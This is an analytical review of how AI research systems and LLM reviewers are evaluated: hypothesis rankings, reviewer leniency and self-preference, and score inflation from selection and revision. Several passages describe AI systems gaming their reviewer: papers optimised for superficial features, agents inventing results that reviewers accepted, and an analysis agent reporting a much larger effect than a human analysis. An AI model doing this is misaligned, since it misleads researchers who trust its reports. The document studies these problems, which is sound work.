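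In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the research team's result that cf-PICIs take tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and so reach a wider range of hosts. The team also assessed the next four hypotheses in the ranking, and reports that some of the five opened new lines of research in its laboratories.

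The dispute is over how much of the answer had already been published. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quotes a *New Scientist* report that the team had published a 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails, and that the system had received this paper as input. At the time, the researchers believed the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explains how they cross between species.

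Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* and Imperial both call the result unpublished. That is true of the experiments and the final step, but critics are right that the central idea, stolen tails, was in a paper the system had read. Penadés replied that everything had been published "but in different bits" and that the system had put the pieces together. The system may have found the mechanism simply because it missed the supposed restriction to a single cell, which had held the researchers back. Proposing the right mechanism is still useful, but it is a smaller result than working out ten years of research from nothing.

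The case is even weaker as a test of the ranking. If one of the top five hypotheses was correct, random ordering would have put it first one time in five. A judge that checks hypotheses against the literature may also favour the one closest to a paper it has read, which in this case would have been the correct one. The team also chose a question that they knew had an answer, whereas a scientist using the system normally doesn't know whether any hypothesis in the list is true.

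### Laboratory tests of the co-scientist's drug candidates

In other tests, no one knew the answer in advance. The co-scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Scientists reviewed the proposals and chose which to test, and the candidates inhibited tumour activity in cell lines. For liver fibrosis, or scarring, the system proposed targets among the mechanisms that switch genes on and off. Drugs aimed at those targets reduced scar formation in organoids, which are small, lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue.

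These results show that the system can propose candidates that have an effect in a dish, but they do not measure how well the tournament ranks ideas. In the leukaemia work, human experts chose among the proposals before the experiments, so a success reflects their judgement as well as the system's. To test the ranking, the scientists would have to run blind experiments on both high- and low-ranked candidates and compare the success rates. They would also need to test plausible drugs picked at random, since some existing drugs will probably inhibit cancer cells in a dish however they are chosen.

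*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) says that experts judged the co-scientist's biomedical hypotheses favourably, but in a small number of case studies. It treats writing plausible hypotheses as a largely solved problem and deciding which ones are correct as the harder one.

### Robin: agreement with experts, and two readings of one experiment

In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared a system's ranking with that of experts. Robin, from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, proposes drugs for a given disease, and people then test them in a laboratory. The main demonstration was on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain retinal cells engulf and clear away waste, and proposed 30 existing drugs or combinations that might help them do this.

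Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged these candidates in pairs. Robin compared a random 300 of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 candidates, about 20 for each candidate. Robin then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength s so that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Elo ratings use the same assumption, but the Bradley–Terry model fits all the comparisons at once, so their order doesn't matter.

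On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 for two random lists of ten from the same 30. This is good agreement, but Ghareeb and colleagues had asked experts to compare pairs of Robin's hypotheses and had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the judge's prompt from the results. It is unclear from the methods section whether the experts' top ten came from different comparisons. If it came from the same ones, the agreement partly reflects expert choices that were used to write the judge's prompt.

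The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When it saw the same pair again, it made the same choice 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the experts, where 50 per cent would be expected by chance. If an expert has a real preference in every pair but picks it only some of the time, a repeat rate of 61 per cent means picking it about 73 per cent of the time. Even a judge that knew every expert's real preferences would then disagree with about a quarter of their individual choices, so a model can disagree with some expert votes without being wrong. But consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because one that always preferred the longer report would be perfectly consistent.

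The researchers tested the top five candidates, then studied one of them, Y-27632, in more detail. Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that Y-27632 helps the same type of cell engulf material, so the result was partly known. After Robin received the laboratory data, the researchers tested ten more drugs in a second round. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632. Its selection drew on the experimental data, so its success cannot be credited to the ranking alone. As with the leukaemia drugs, the researchers report no tests of candidates from the bottom of the list.

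The estimated size of ripasudil's effect depends on who analysed the data. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, found that the drug increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst also removed a background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues say that this signal was minimal, so it does not obviously explain a more than fourfold difference. Both analyses found that the drug worked, but a reader who saw only Finch's figure would think the effect was much larger than the human analysis found, even though the figure came from a real experiment. A laboratory test counts as fully external only if someone outside the system also analyses the results.

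### When people choose from the same list

Larger comparisons are possible for research ideas in computing, because people can judge many of them quickly. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers with ideas generated by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventy-nine reviewers scored the ideas without carrying them out.

The researchers then tested whether language models could predict the reviewers' scores. They took the ideas in the top and bottom quarters and measured how often a model put each one in the correct half. *ResearchCube* reports that Claude 3.5 was right 53.3 per cent of the time when it compared ideas in pairs, and that the human experts agreed with one another 56.1 per cent of the time. A developer could truthfully call this near-human performance, although neither figure is much better than the 50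 per cent expected from guessing.

More direct evidence against the agent's own ranking is that the ideas it ranked highest differed substantially from the ones experts liked best. In one condition of the study, a person chose which of the agent's ideas to submit, and reviewers tended to score those ideas higher on every criterion than the ones the agent chose. By the reviewers' standards, the agent had generated better ideas than the ones it ranked first.

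How a developer gets a ranking from a model may matter, as well as which model they use. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* reports that scoring scientific hypotheses from a model's logits, the raw numbers used to choose each word, ranked them better than asking the model for its judgment.

### When people carry out the ideas

All of these comparisons treat expert opinion as the standard, but experts have to guess whether an untested idea will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how accurate these guesses are in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea from the earlier study, 24 from the AI agent and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code on nearly the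 same form as before.

| Criterion (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, reviewers preferred the AI ideas to the human ideas on every criterion. Afterwards, overall scores fell by about two points for the AI ideas and about 0.6 for the human ideas. Because both fell, some of the drop probably comes from a stricter standard for finished work, but the AI ideas fell by about 1.3 points more. The researchers did not choose ideas by their earlier scores, so the drop can't be explained by a few lucky high scores returning to normal.

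The ranking of the two groups reversed, but this result is less certain than the fall. When Si and colleagues counted each review separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every criterion in the table except novelty. But the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent, and when the researchers counted each project once, none of the differences was significant.

The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might prove ineffective. Once there were results, reviewers looked at whether the method beat simple alternatives, how much computing it needed and whether the experiments were rigorous. Several AI ideas had also called for studies that were too expensive to run. For six of them, the researchers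 carrying out the ideas replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic scoring. Excluding these six did not change the main findings.

The people who carried out the AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other group, which could have made the results worse. But reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless work on the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation.

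Experts' scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. A model that perfectly reproduced the experts' initial ratings would therefore have been poor at picking which ideas would turn out well, and would have overrated the AI ideas by about two points. So agreement with experts is weak evidence that a system can rank untested ideas well.

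The evidence is narrow because all the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and the agent used a model from 2024. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past experiments to predict which ideas will work. Using such a model as the tournament judge would bring the rankings closer to the ideas' likely results, but a developer would still have to test the model on untried ideas.

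## What makes a language-model reviewer more generous than people

Agent Laboratory's automated reviewer scored papers 2.3 points higher than the students who read them did, and several causes could have contributed to that gap. A reviewer may be generous to all papers, only to machine-written papers, or only to papers from its own model family. It may also miss errors, reward good prose, or lack the evidence that would lower its score. Each cause needs a different remedy. A developer can measure general leniency on human-written papers and subtract it, but that correction would not remove extra points given only to machine-written papers.

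### Leniency toward weak papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper–review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a paper or review as LLM-assisted if the share was above 15 per cent. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

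| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to both LLM-assisted papers and other papers, and the increase seemed to be 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind, this difference shrank to 0.10 points, which may be due to chance. Among accepted papers, the difference was not statistically significant.

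Leniency toward weak papers can make LLM-assisted reviews appear to favour LLM-assisted papers. These reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but scored strong papers about the same. LLM-assisted papers benefited more often because they made up 6.2 per cent of the weakest group and 2.2 per cent of the strongest.

People still chose those ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. At ICLR 2025, its ratings were 1.6 points higher than the human ratings for human-written papers and 2.2 points higher for LLM-assisted papers. Among accepted papers, its ratings were about 0.7 points higher for both kinds.

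The students gave Agent Laboratory's papers an average of 3.8, so a reviewer that gave every paper a 6 would score them 2.2 points higher, even with no preference for machine-written work.

Leniency depends on the question a developer asks as well as on the model, so the same model can be harsh when the task changes. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide as an area chair, it accepted 44, while the conference had accepted 107. GPT-4o was also harsh in Beel and colleagues' test of The AI Scientist's reviewer.

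To isolate the effect of leniency, a developer could have people and the internal reviewer score the same human-written papers, ranging from poor to excellent. This would show the usual gap between the reviewer's scores and people's at each level of human score. If the gap is the same for machine-written papers with the same human scores, leniency is enough to explain it.

### A taste for machine-written text

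Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, found a larger advantage for machine-written papers. They gave a research agent the keywords of 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, and it wrote a paper on the same subject as each one. The agent used two DeepSeek models, R1 for ideas and V3 for writing. R1 also ran all 200 papers through a simulated peer review, with three referees, an author reply, a second round of scores and an area chair. A paper passed if its seven scores averaged at least 6.

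The reviewer accepted 78 per cent of the machine-written papers and 49 per cent of the human-written ones, although their average scores differed by only 0.27 points (6.21 and 5.94). This small difference had a large effect on acceptance because many papers scored close to the pass mark.

The machine-written papers might have been better, so Li and colleagues asked people to compare some of them with the human-written ones. They chose the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, in which the machine-written papers averaged 6.5 and the human-written ones 5.68. Thirteen annotators with at least graduate-level training in computer science took part, and two independently judged each pair. They did not know which paper was which, and the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers so that these would not reveal their origin.

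The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7 per cent) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3 per cent), and called the other 3 ties. They did not share the reviewer's clear preference for the machine-written papers in these pairs. However, if the annotators had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four, so the result does not show that the human papers were better.

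The check probably overstates the usual disagreement because it covered only the pairs with the largest score differences, where the reviewer is most likely to have made a large error. Nobody compared the other 85 pairs, and six of the thirteen annotators had never reviewed a paper before.

Running experiments would have taken too long in this study, so the agent predicted its results and wrote them up. The reviewer accepted 78 papers that reported these predicted results. The annotators also could not tell that the results were predicted, and they preferred such a paper in a third of their judgements.

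Language models' preference for machine-written text extends beyond research papers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same product, paper or film. For products, every model chose the machine-written text more often than people did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. For paper abstracts, the models chose it about 61 per cent of the time.

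The best test of whether AI reviewers prefer machine-written text would have people and AI reviewers score human-written and machine-written papers on the same form. If the AI reviewers overrate the machine-written papers more than human-written papers that people scored the same, they have a preference that general leniency can't explain.

### Favouring its own model family

A developer who uses one company's models to both write and review papers also has to consider self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output or that of other models in its family. Comparing a reviewer's scores for its own family's papers with its scores for other papers is not enough to measure this bias, because one set of papers may be better.

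A crossed design solves this by having every reviewer score every system's papers. In the invented example below, models A and B each write papers and review both sets.

| | Papers by A | Papers by B | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Reviewer B | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Reviewer A scores its own papers 0.8 points above B's papers, which looks like strong self-preference. Reviewer B scores its own papers 0.2 points below A's, which looks like the reverse. But both reviewers prefer A's papers, perhaps because they are better. The useful figure is how much more strongly reviewer A prefers them:

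(6.4 − 5.6) − (5.9 − 5.7) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

Statisticians call this figure the interaction. If reviewer A became one point more generous to everyone, its scores would rise to 7.4 and 6.6, and the interaction would still be 0.6. It would also stay at 0.6 if both reviewers scored A's papers half a point higher. General differences in reviewer severity or paper quality therefore don't affect it.

The interaction is the sum of A's bonus for its own papers and B's bonus for its own, and how much comes from each cannot be determined from the table. If the bonuses are equal, each is 0.3 points. Apart from these bonuses, reviewer A would then score papers 0.2 points higher than reviewer B, and both reviewers would rate A's papers 0.5 points above B's. Those three figures reproduce all four scores exactly.

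The calculation assumes that both reviewers spread their scores equally widely. If A's papers really are 0.8 points better and reviewer B's scores span only a quarter of reviewer A's range, the same four scores would appear without any self-preference. This is a realistic risk, because Sharma and colleagues found that AI reviewers often compress their scores. Having both reviewers score a common set of human-written papers would show whether their spreads differ.

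*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models favour answers from their own model family. Judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers to general questions. No judge assessed its own answers, only those from a sibling model in the same family. When the researchers looked at each judge's choices separately, Alibaba's Qwen models seemed to favour their own family by 16 percentage points and the Yi models not at all, but that comparison mostly measured how good each family's answers were. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families favoured their own by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6.

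The bonus remained after the researchers adjusted for human judgements of quality. Familiarity may explain part of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, as text from other families, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues caution that this statistical association does not prove that familiarity causes the bonus.

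Other recent tests disagree about the size of the effect, and some find none:

- In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the names of the models made little difference.
- Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own text in Laurito and colleagues' data. For paper abstracts, the estimate was one percentage point in the opposite direction, and the data would probably have revealed a preference of about five points.
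- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after removing real differences in quality and the opinions that all the judges shared.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how studies measure self-preference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark that uses errors planted in real scientific papers, points out that a judge that is generous to everyone will also seem to favour its own model family if the study looks only at that family's results.

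In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote 117 papers on 13 computing topics, and each agent reviewed every paper. The researchers released all 351 reviews, so outsiders can calculate how scores depend on the pairing of writer and reviewer.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer model may overrate papers written by its own model family because it misses the same errors, even if it doesn't favour that family. Suppose that a draft contains ten errors, and the model that wrote it recognises and corrects six. A reviewer running on the same model would find none of the remaining four, while an independent reviewer that also recognises six errors in ten would find two or three.

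*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same errors in their own output and in outside text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. Prompting a model with a word that signals a correction removed most of this gap. Much of the failure therefore comes from not checking the output, which a separate reviewing step could partly fix even with the same model.

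It is less clear whether using a different model as the reviewer is any better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so more often when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, but also when both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

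When models act as judges, using one from a different developer may help even less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, and judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. At that correlation, averaging ten judges reduces random error only about as much as averaging three or four independent ones.

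Reviews of scientific papers show similar overlap. Kim and colleagues, who used AI reviewers from three developers, found that criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper in a *Nature* journal overlapped 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two human referees. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment on 60 ICLR papers, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores.

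Shared errors can also make reviewers too harsh. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge made many of the same mistakes, and both tended to score work lower than human raters did. Shared blind spots raise scores only when they cause reviewers to miss faults in the paper.

To isolate the effect, researchers could plant known errors in papers that the author model has revised, and compare how many that model and an outside model find. They would also need to plant errors in human-written papers, to check whether the outside model is a better reviewer in general.

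### Polish and confident wording

AI reviewers may also reward a paper's presentation. Baumann and colleagues found in 2026 that cosmetic rewriting raises AI review scores even when the science stays the same.

Li and colleagues looked for the features that reviewers reward. Papers with more varied vocabulary and longer or more complex words tended to score higher, while longer papers scored slightly lower. The strongest correlation was only 0.28. The researchers also pooled human-written and machine-written papers, so if the reviewer favoured machine-written papers for another reason, any feature common in those papers would also correlate with the score. The correlations therefore suggest, but do not establish, what a reviewer responds to.

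For papers written by AI agents, the evidence comes from people reading the reviews. Zhang and colleagues scored their 117 papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that sees only the manuscript. They concluded that it rewarded polished framing and ideas that sounded plausible but would not work.

The evidence that AI reviewers favor confident claims is weaker. Li and colleagues found that the AI reviewer gave lower scores to human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, such as "limitation", "failure" and "bias". Many of those papers were about risks or flaws in AI, so the reviewer may have disliked the subject more than the cautious wording. Machine-written papers scored higher with more negative words, although their overall tone stayed positive. Zhang and colleagues also found that the Stanford reviewer rewarded negative results that looked honest, which does not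 fit a simple preference for bold claims.

A direct test would have both AI reviewers and people score versions of a paper that differ only in how strongly they state their conclusions. People may reward confidence too, in which case it would not explain why AI reviewers are more generous.

### Evidence outside the paper

Most internal reviewers, such as the Automated Reviewer, judge a paper from its text alone, without code, logs or a literature search, so a fault that is not visible in the text cannot lower their scores.

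Zhang and colleagues compared the Stanford reviewer's scores with those from a review in which the three agents could open each paper's code and logs and check its references online. Both used ICLR's ten-point scale.

| Author of the papers | Manuscript only | With code and logs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 5.45 | 4.60 | −0.85 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 4.93 | 4.51 | −0.42 |
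| Kimi Code (Moonshot AI) | 4.24 | 3.38 | −0.86 |

Claude Code's papers scored about half a point higher than Codex's when reviewers saw only the manuscripts, but almost the same when they also saw the code and logs. Each paper's three reviewers included the agent that had written it, so any bonus an agent gave its own papers was too small to keep Claude Code's lead from shrinking.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidence, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. The three agents might have been harsher than the Stanford reviewer even without the code. A cleaner test would give the same model the same form and the same papers twice, once with the supporting files and once without.

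Human referees often read only the paper, as the language model does, and so did the students who scored Agent Laboratory's reports. When neither side sees the code, its absence cannot by itself explain why the model is more generous. People may partly make up for the missing evidence with their knowledge of earlier work and some suspicion of results that look too good. The missing evidence matters more when the model's scores are compared with an audit.

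The Stanford reviewer's scores also show how a realistic average can mislead. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 200 human-written ICLR 2025 papers, half accepted and half rejected. It gave the accepted papers an average of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, while human referees gave them 6.54 and 5.02. Weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32 per cent, its average was 5.42, close to the human average of 5.51, but it was about 0.3 points more generous than the referees to rejected papers and nearly a point harsher on accepted ones.

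### Which causes researchers have found in AI scientist papers

Much of the evidence comes from human-written papers or from text unrelated to research. The table separates this evidence from the evidence on machine-written papers.

| Cause | Evidence on machine-written papers | Evidence on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency toward weak papers | Fits Agent Laboratory's gap, but nobody has isolated it there | Strong, from thousands of ICLR papers |
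| Taste for machine-written text | Li and colleagues, on papers with predicted results | Strong for product descriptions |
| Own-family preference | Not established | Mixed, from none to about 8 percentage points |
| Shared blind spots | Not isolated | Strong for correlated errors, less direct for their effect on scores |
| Polish | Zhang and colleagues' reading of the reviews | Baumann and colleagues, on ICLR papers |
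| Confident claims | Mixed signs | Weak |
| Missing evidence | Lower scores with code and logs, but different reviewers | Not tested separately in these studies |

Using a reviewer model from another developer should remove any bonus that a model gives to work from its own family, but the other causes of generosity may remain. Li and colleagues tested this on three of their ten topics by adding reviewers from OpenAI and Google.

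| Reviewer | Human papers | Papers written by DeepSeek models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | +0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | +0.35 |

The two reviewers from other developers favoured the machine-written papers by 0.27 points on average, almost exactly as much as DeepSeek's own model did. Gemini's preference was larger than DeepSeek's.

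In the invented crossed example, suppose people had also scored A's papers and given them an average of 4.3. Reviewer A's score of 6.4 would then be 2.1 points too high, and reviewer B's score of 5.9 would be 1.6 points too high. Switching from reviewer A to reviewer B would remove half a point, 0.2 of which comes only from reviewer B being harsher, and would leave about three-quarters of the gap.

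Agents4Science comes closest to such a comparison on real papers, because AI reviewers from three developers and human experts used the same guidelines. However, the experts read only 79 papers, which were chosen using the AI scores, and Bianchi and colleagues do not break the results down by the model that wrote each paper. The AI reviewers also differed by nearly two points in average severity, so switching to another developer's reviewer can change a score by more than a family bonus probably would. A developer who switches to an outside reviewer would still need to check its scores against human scores.

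## How choosing and revising papers by score raises the score

Published scores can be inflated even if the reviewer has none of these biases. Suppose a reviewer scores papers too high as often as too low, and its average over many papers matches the average people would give. If a system writes 24 papers and its developers publish only the one with the highest score, that paper probably came first partly because the reviewer overrated it. This inflation from picking the best of many attempts is called the selection effect.

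### The size of the effect

A simple model treats each score as true quality plus an error:

S = T + E

T is the average score that a very large panel of outside judges would give the paper. E is the reviewer's error, which averages zero over many papers. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality:

r = Var(T) / Var(S)

If quality and error are unrelated and both follow bell curves, a paper that scores d points above the average is expected to be only r × d points better than the average paper, where r is the score's reliability. The remaining (1 − r) × d points are error. With a reliability of 0.25, a paper that scores two points above the average is probably about half a point better.

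The highest of N scores lies, on average, σ × m above the mean. Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m is the expected maximum of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying by the error share gives the expected excess in the winner's score:

excess = (1 − r) × σ × m

For 24 attempts, m is about 1.95. With a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.25, the excess is 0.75 × 1 × 1.95, or about 1.5 points. If the system's papers average 4, the top-scoring paper gets about 6, but outside judges would give it about 4.5. On the NeurIPS 2022 form, 4.5 is borderline and 6 is a weak accept.

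| Attempts | m | Excess, r = 0.25 | Real gain, r = 0.25 | Excess, r = 0.75 | Real gain, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.15 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.88 |

Reliability matters more than the number of attempts. Cutting attempts from 24 to 10 removes 0.3 points of excess, while raising reliability from 0.25 to 0.75 removes 1 point.

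A reliability of 0.25 is not pessimistic for a single review. If two judges are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, the correlation between their scores equals their reliability. For two human referees at ICLR 2026, that correlation was 0.14 to 0.18. With five reviews whose errors are unrelated, the excess for 24 attempts falls from 1.46 to 0.46, though five reviews from the same model would lower it less.

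The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The attempts are independent draws from one pool.** If they are 24 versions of one paper, their quality probably varies less than that of 24 unrelated papers. Reliability within that pool is then lower, and almost all of the winner's lead may be error.
- **Scores follow a bell curve.** A ceiling of 10 reduces the excess, and occasional wildly generous reviews increase it.
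- **Errors are equally large for good and bad papers.** If the reviewer is more erratic on weak papers, a weak paper is more likely to win.
- **The reviewer is right on average.** If it is also a point too lenient, that point adds to the excess.

### When people choose instead

People, not an internal reviewer, picked the three papers for the ICLR workshop, so the formula applies to the Automated Reviewer's scores for them only to the extent that people and the model overrate the same things.

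Chosen papers are unlikely to be typical of the system's output, whoever picks them. When the internal reviewer picks them, the scores it gave them are also too high for their actual quality.

The selection effect can also appear in human scores. The successful workshop paper had the highest average of three papers, so some of its lead over the other two may be luck.

### Choosing the best of 100 papers

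One study, *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), gives both internal and human scores for papers that an internal reviewer picked. The researchers trained one language model to write machine-learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to score them from 1 to 10. CycleReviewer learned from human reviews of ICLR 2024 submissions. To save time, the researchers had the writing model invent its experimental results.

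CycleReviewer gave a typical paper from the system a score of 5.36. When the system wrote 100 papers and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest, the papers it kept averaged 7.02. Papers accepted by conferences averaged only 5.69, so the papers the system kept looked clearly better than published work.

Three experts in language technology then each scored ten of these winners under the ICLR 2024 guidelines, with all author details removed. Their scores averaged 4.8, about 2.2 points below CycleReviewer's. ICLR's referees gave that year's submissions an average of 5.5 and the accepted papers 6.4.

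Selection can explain only part of the gap. Choosing the best of 100 raised the score by 1.66 points, so selection can have inflated it by at most that much, even if the scores contained no information about quality. At least 0.56 points of the gap must come from something else, such as stricter experts or the way the system was trained.

Papers by The AI Scientist offer a control, because CycleReviewer played no part in producing them. CycleReviewer gave ten of them an average of 4.31, and the experts gave papers from the same system 3.6, a gap of 0.7 points. The gap was 2.2 points for papers by CycleResearcher, which CycleReviewer had helped to train and whose papers it had helped to select. The comparison is approximate because the experts may not have read the same ten AI Scientist papers. DeepReviewer gave six public CycleResearcher papers an average of 3.92, also far below CycleReviewer's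 7.02.

### Using the reviewer as a reward

Weng and colleagues also used CycleReviewer's scores to train the writing model. The model wrote three papers for each of several thousand reference lists. They then trained it to imitate the highest-scoring paper in each set and avoid writing like the lowest-scoring one, and repeated the process with new papers from the trained model.

Training on scores carries a different risk from picking the highest-scoring paper. Random scoring errors mostly cancel out over thousands of examples, but consistent ones do not. If the reviewer always overrates a certain style of introduction, the model will learn to write that way. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their system might learn to get higher scores from the reviewer through superficial features of the writing.

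The average score was 5.12 without the training stage and 5.36 with it. This gain of 0.24 points is about a seventh of the gain from picking the best of 100.

Weng and colleagues trained a second reviewer on different ICLR 2024 papers to check whether the model had merely learned CycleReviewer's quirks. The second reviewer's average score was 5.29, which is 0.07 points lower than CycleReviewer's, although the paper's text gives the difference as 0.14. The researchers see this as a sign that the model had acquired real research skills. But the two reviewers could easily share the same consistent errors, which weakens this evidence, because both started from the same base model and learned from the same conference's reviews.

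### Revising until the reviewer approves

A system can also keep editing one paper until its reviewer accepts it, and each new review is another chance for a mistaken acceptance. The Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 45 per cent of the older ICLR papers that people had rejected. If its errors were independent from one review to the next, a bad paper that never improved would have a 70 per cent chance of being accepted at least once in two reviews and a 95 per cent chance in five. At the human committee's error rate of 17 per cent, the chance would still be 61 per cent after five reviews. Real reviewers repeat some of their errors, so the true figures are lower.

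Some systems combine revision with selection. *APRES* (2026) describes a loop that keeps the best-scoring version of a paper and revises it again to raise its score. The loop keeps a version that scored high by luck until another version scores higher. Human authors could do the same with a public AI reviewer. *Review Arcade* (2026) calls optimising a submission solely for automated reviews "gaming", and simulates it with ten rounds of edits per paper.

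A system's scores for its own papers usually rise during revision. *HLER* (2026), which describes a system for economic research, reports that drafts from 12 runs averaged 4.8 out of 10 at first, 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 at the end. Clarity rose by 2.1 points, the credibility of the study design by 1.4, and novelty by only 0.3. The same reviewer requested the changes and scored the results, so we can't tell from these scores whether the papers improved or only came to suit that reviewer better.

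In the simulated peer review by Li and colleagues, the system revised papers that its AI reviewer had rejected. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 machine-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers. All the machine-written papers passed within two rounds of revision.

Some of that rise would probably have happened without any revision. A group of papers chosen for low scores includes more than its share that scored low by chance, so scoring them again unchanged would tend to move their average toward that of the whole set, which was 6.21 for machine-written papers and 5.94 for human-written ones. The revised human-written papers averaged above 5.94, so revision probably also raised their scores. Rescoring some papers without changing them would have shown how much of the rise came from revision.

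Better wording may account for part of the remainder. Li and colleagues also had a language model reword human-written papers while keeping their content. After the model had reworded 40 per cent of the text, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

The AI reviewers had raised 230 issues with the 22 machine-written papers, and 56 of them could not be fixed by editing the text. Human annotators judged that 81 of the other 174 had improved. Every paper passed, even though only about a third of all the issues had improved.

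### In-loop and held-out scores over five rounds

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) tracked both kinds of score through five rounds of revision on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and 5 borderline acceptances. An AI agent edited each paper's code, ran new experiments and rewrote the text. The in-loop reviewer read only the current manuscript, and its comments guided the next round. The Stanford reviewer scored every version too, but the agent never saw its reviews.

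The scores from the in-loop reviewer, which guided the work, rose steadily. The Stanford reviewer's scores were at a different level but also rose. This is the best evidence here that revising against an AI reviewer can do more than raise that reviewer's own scores. But both reviewers are language models that judge the manuscript, so they may reward the same surface improvements.

Vats and colleagues also had the agent revise papers using one fixed self-review prompt, without the reviewer's comments. Those papers improved much less. However, the Stanford reviewer did not score them, so the comparison relies only on the in-loop reviewer's scores. This gave the guided agent an advantage, because it had revised its papers to address that reviewer's complaints.

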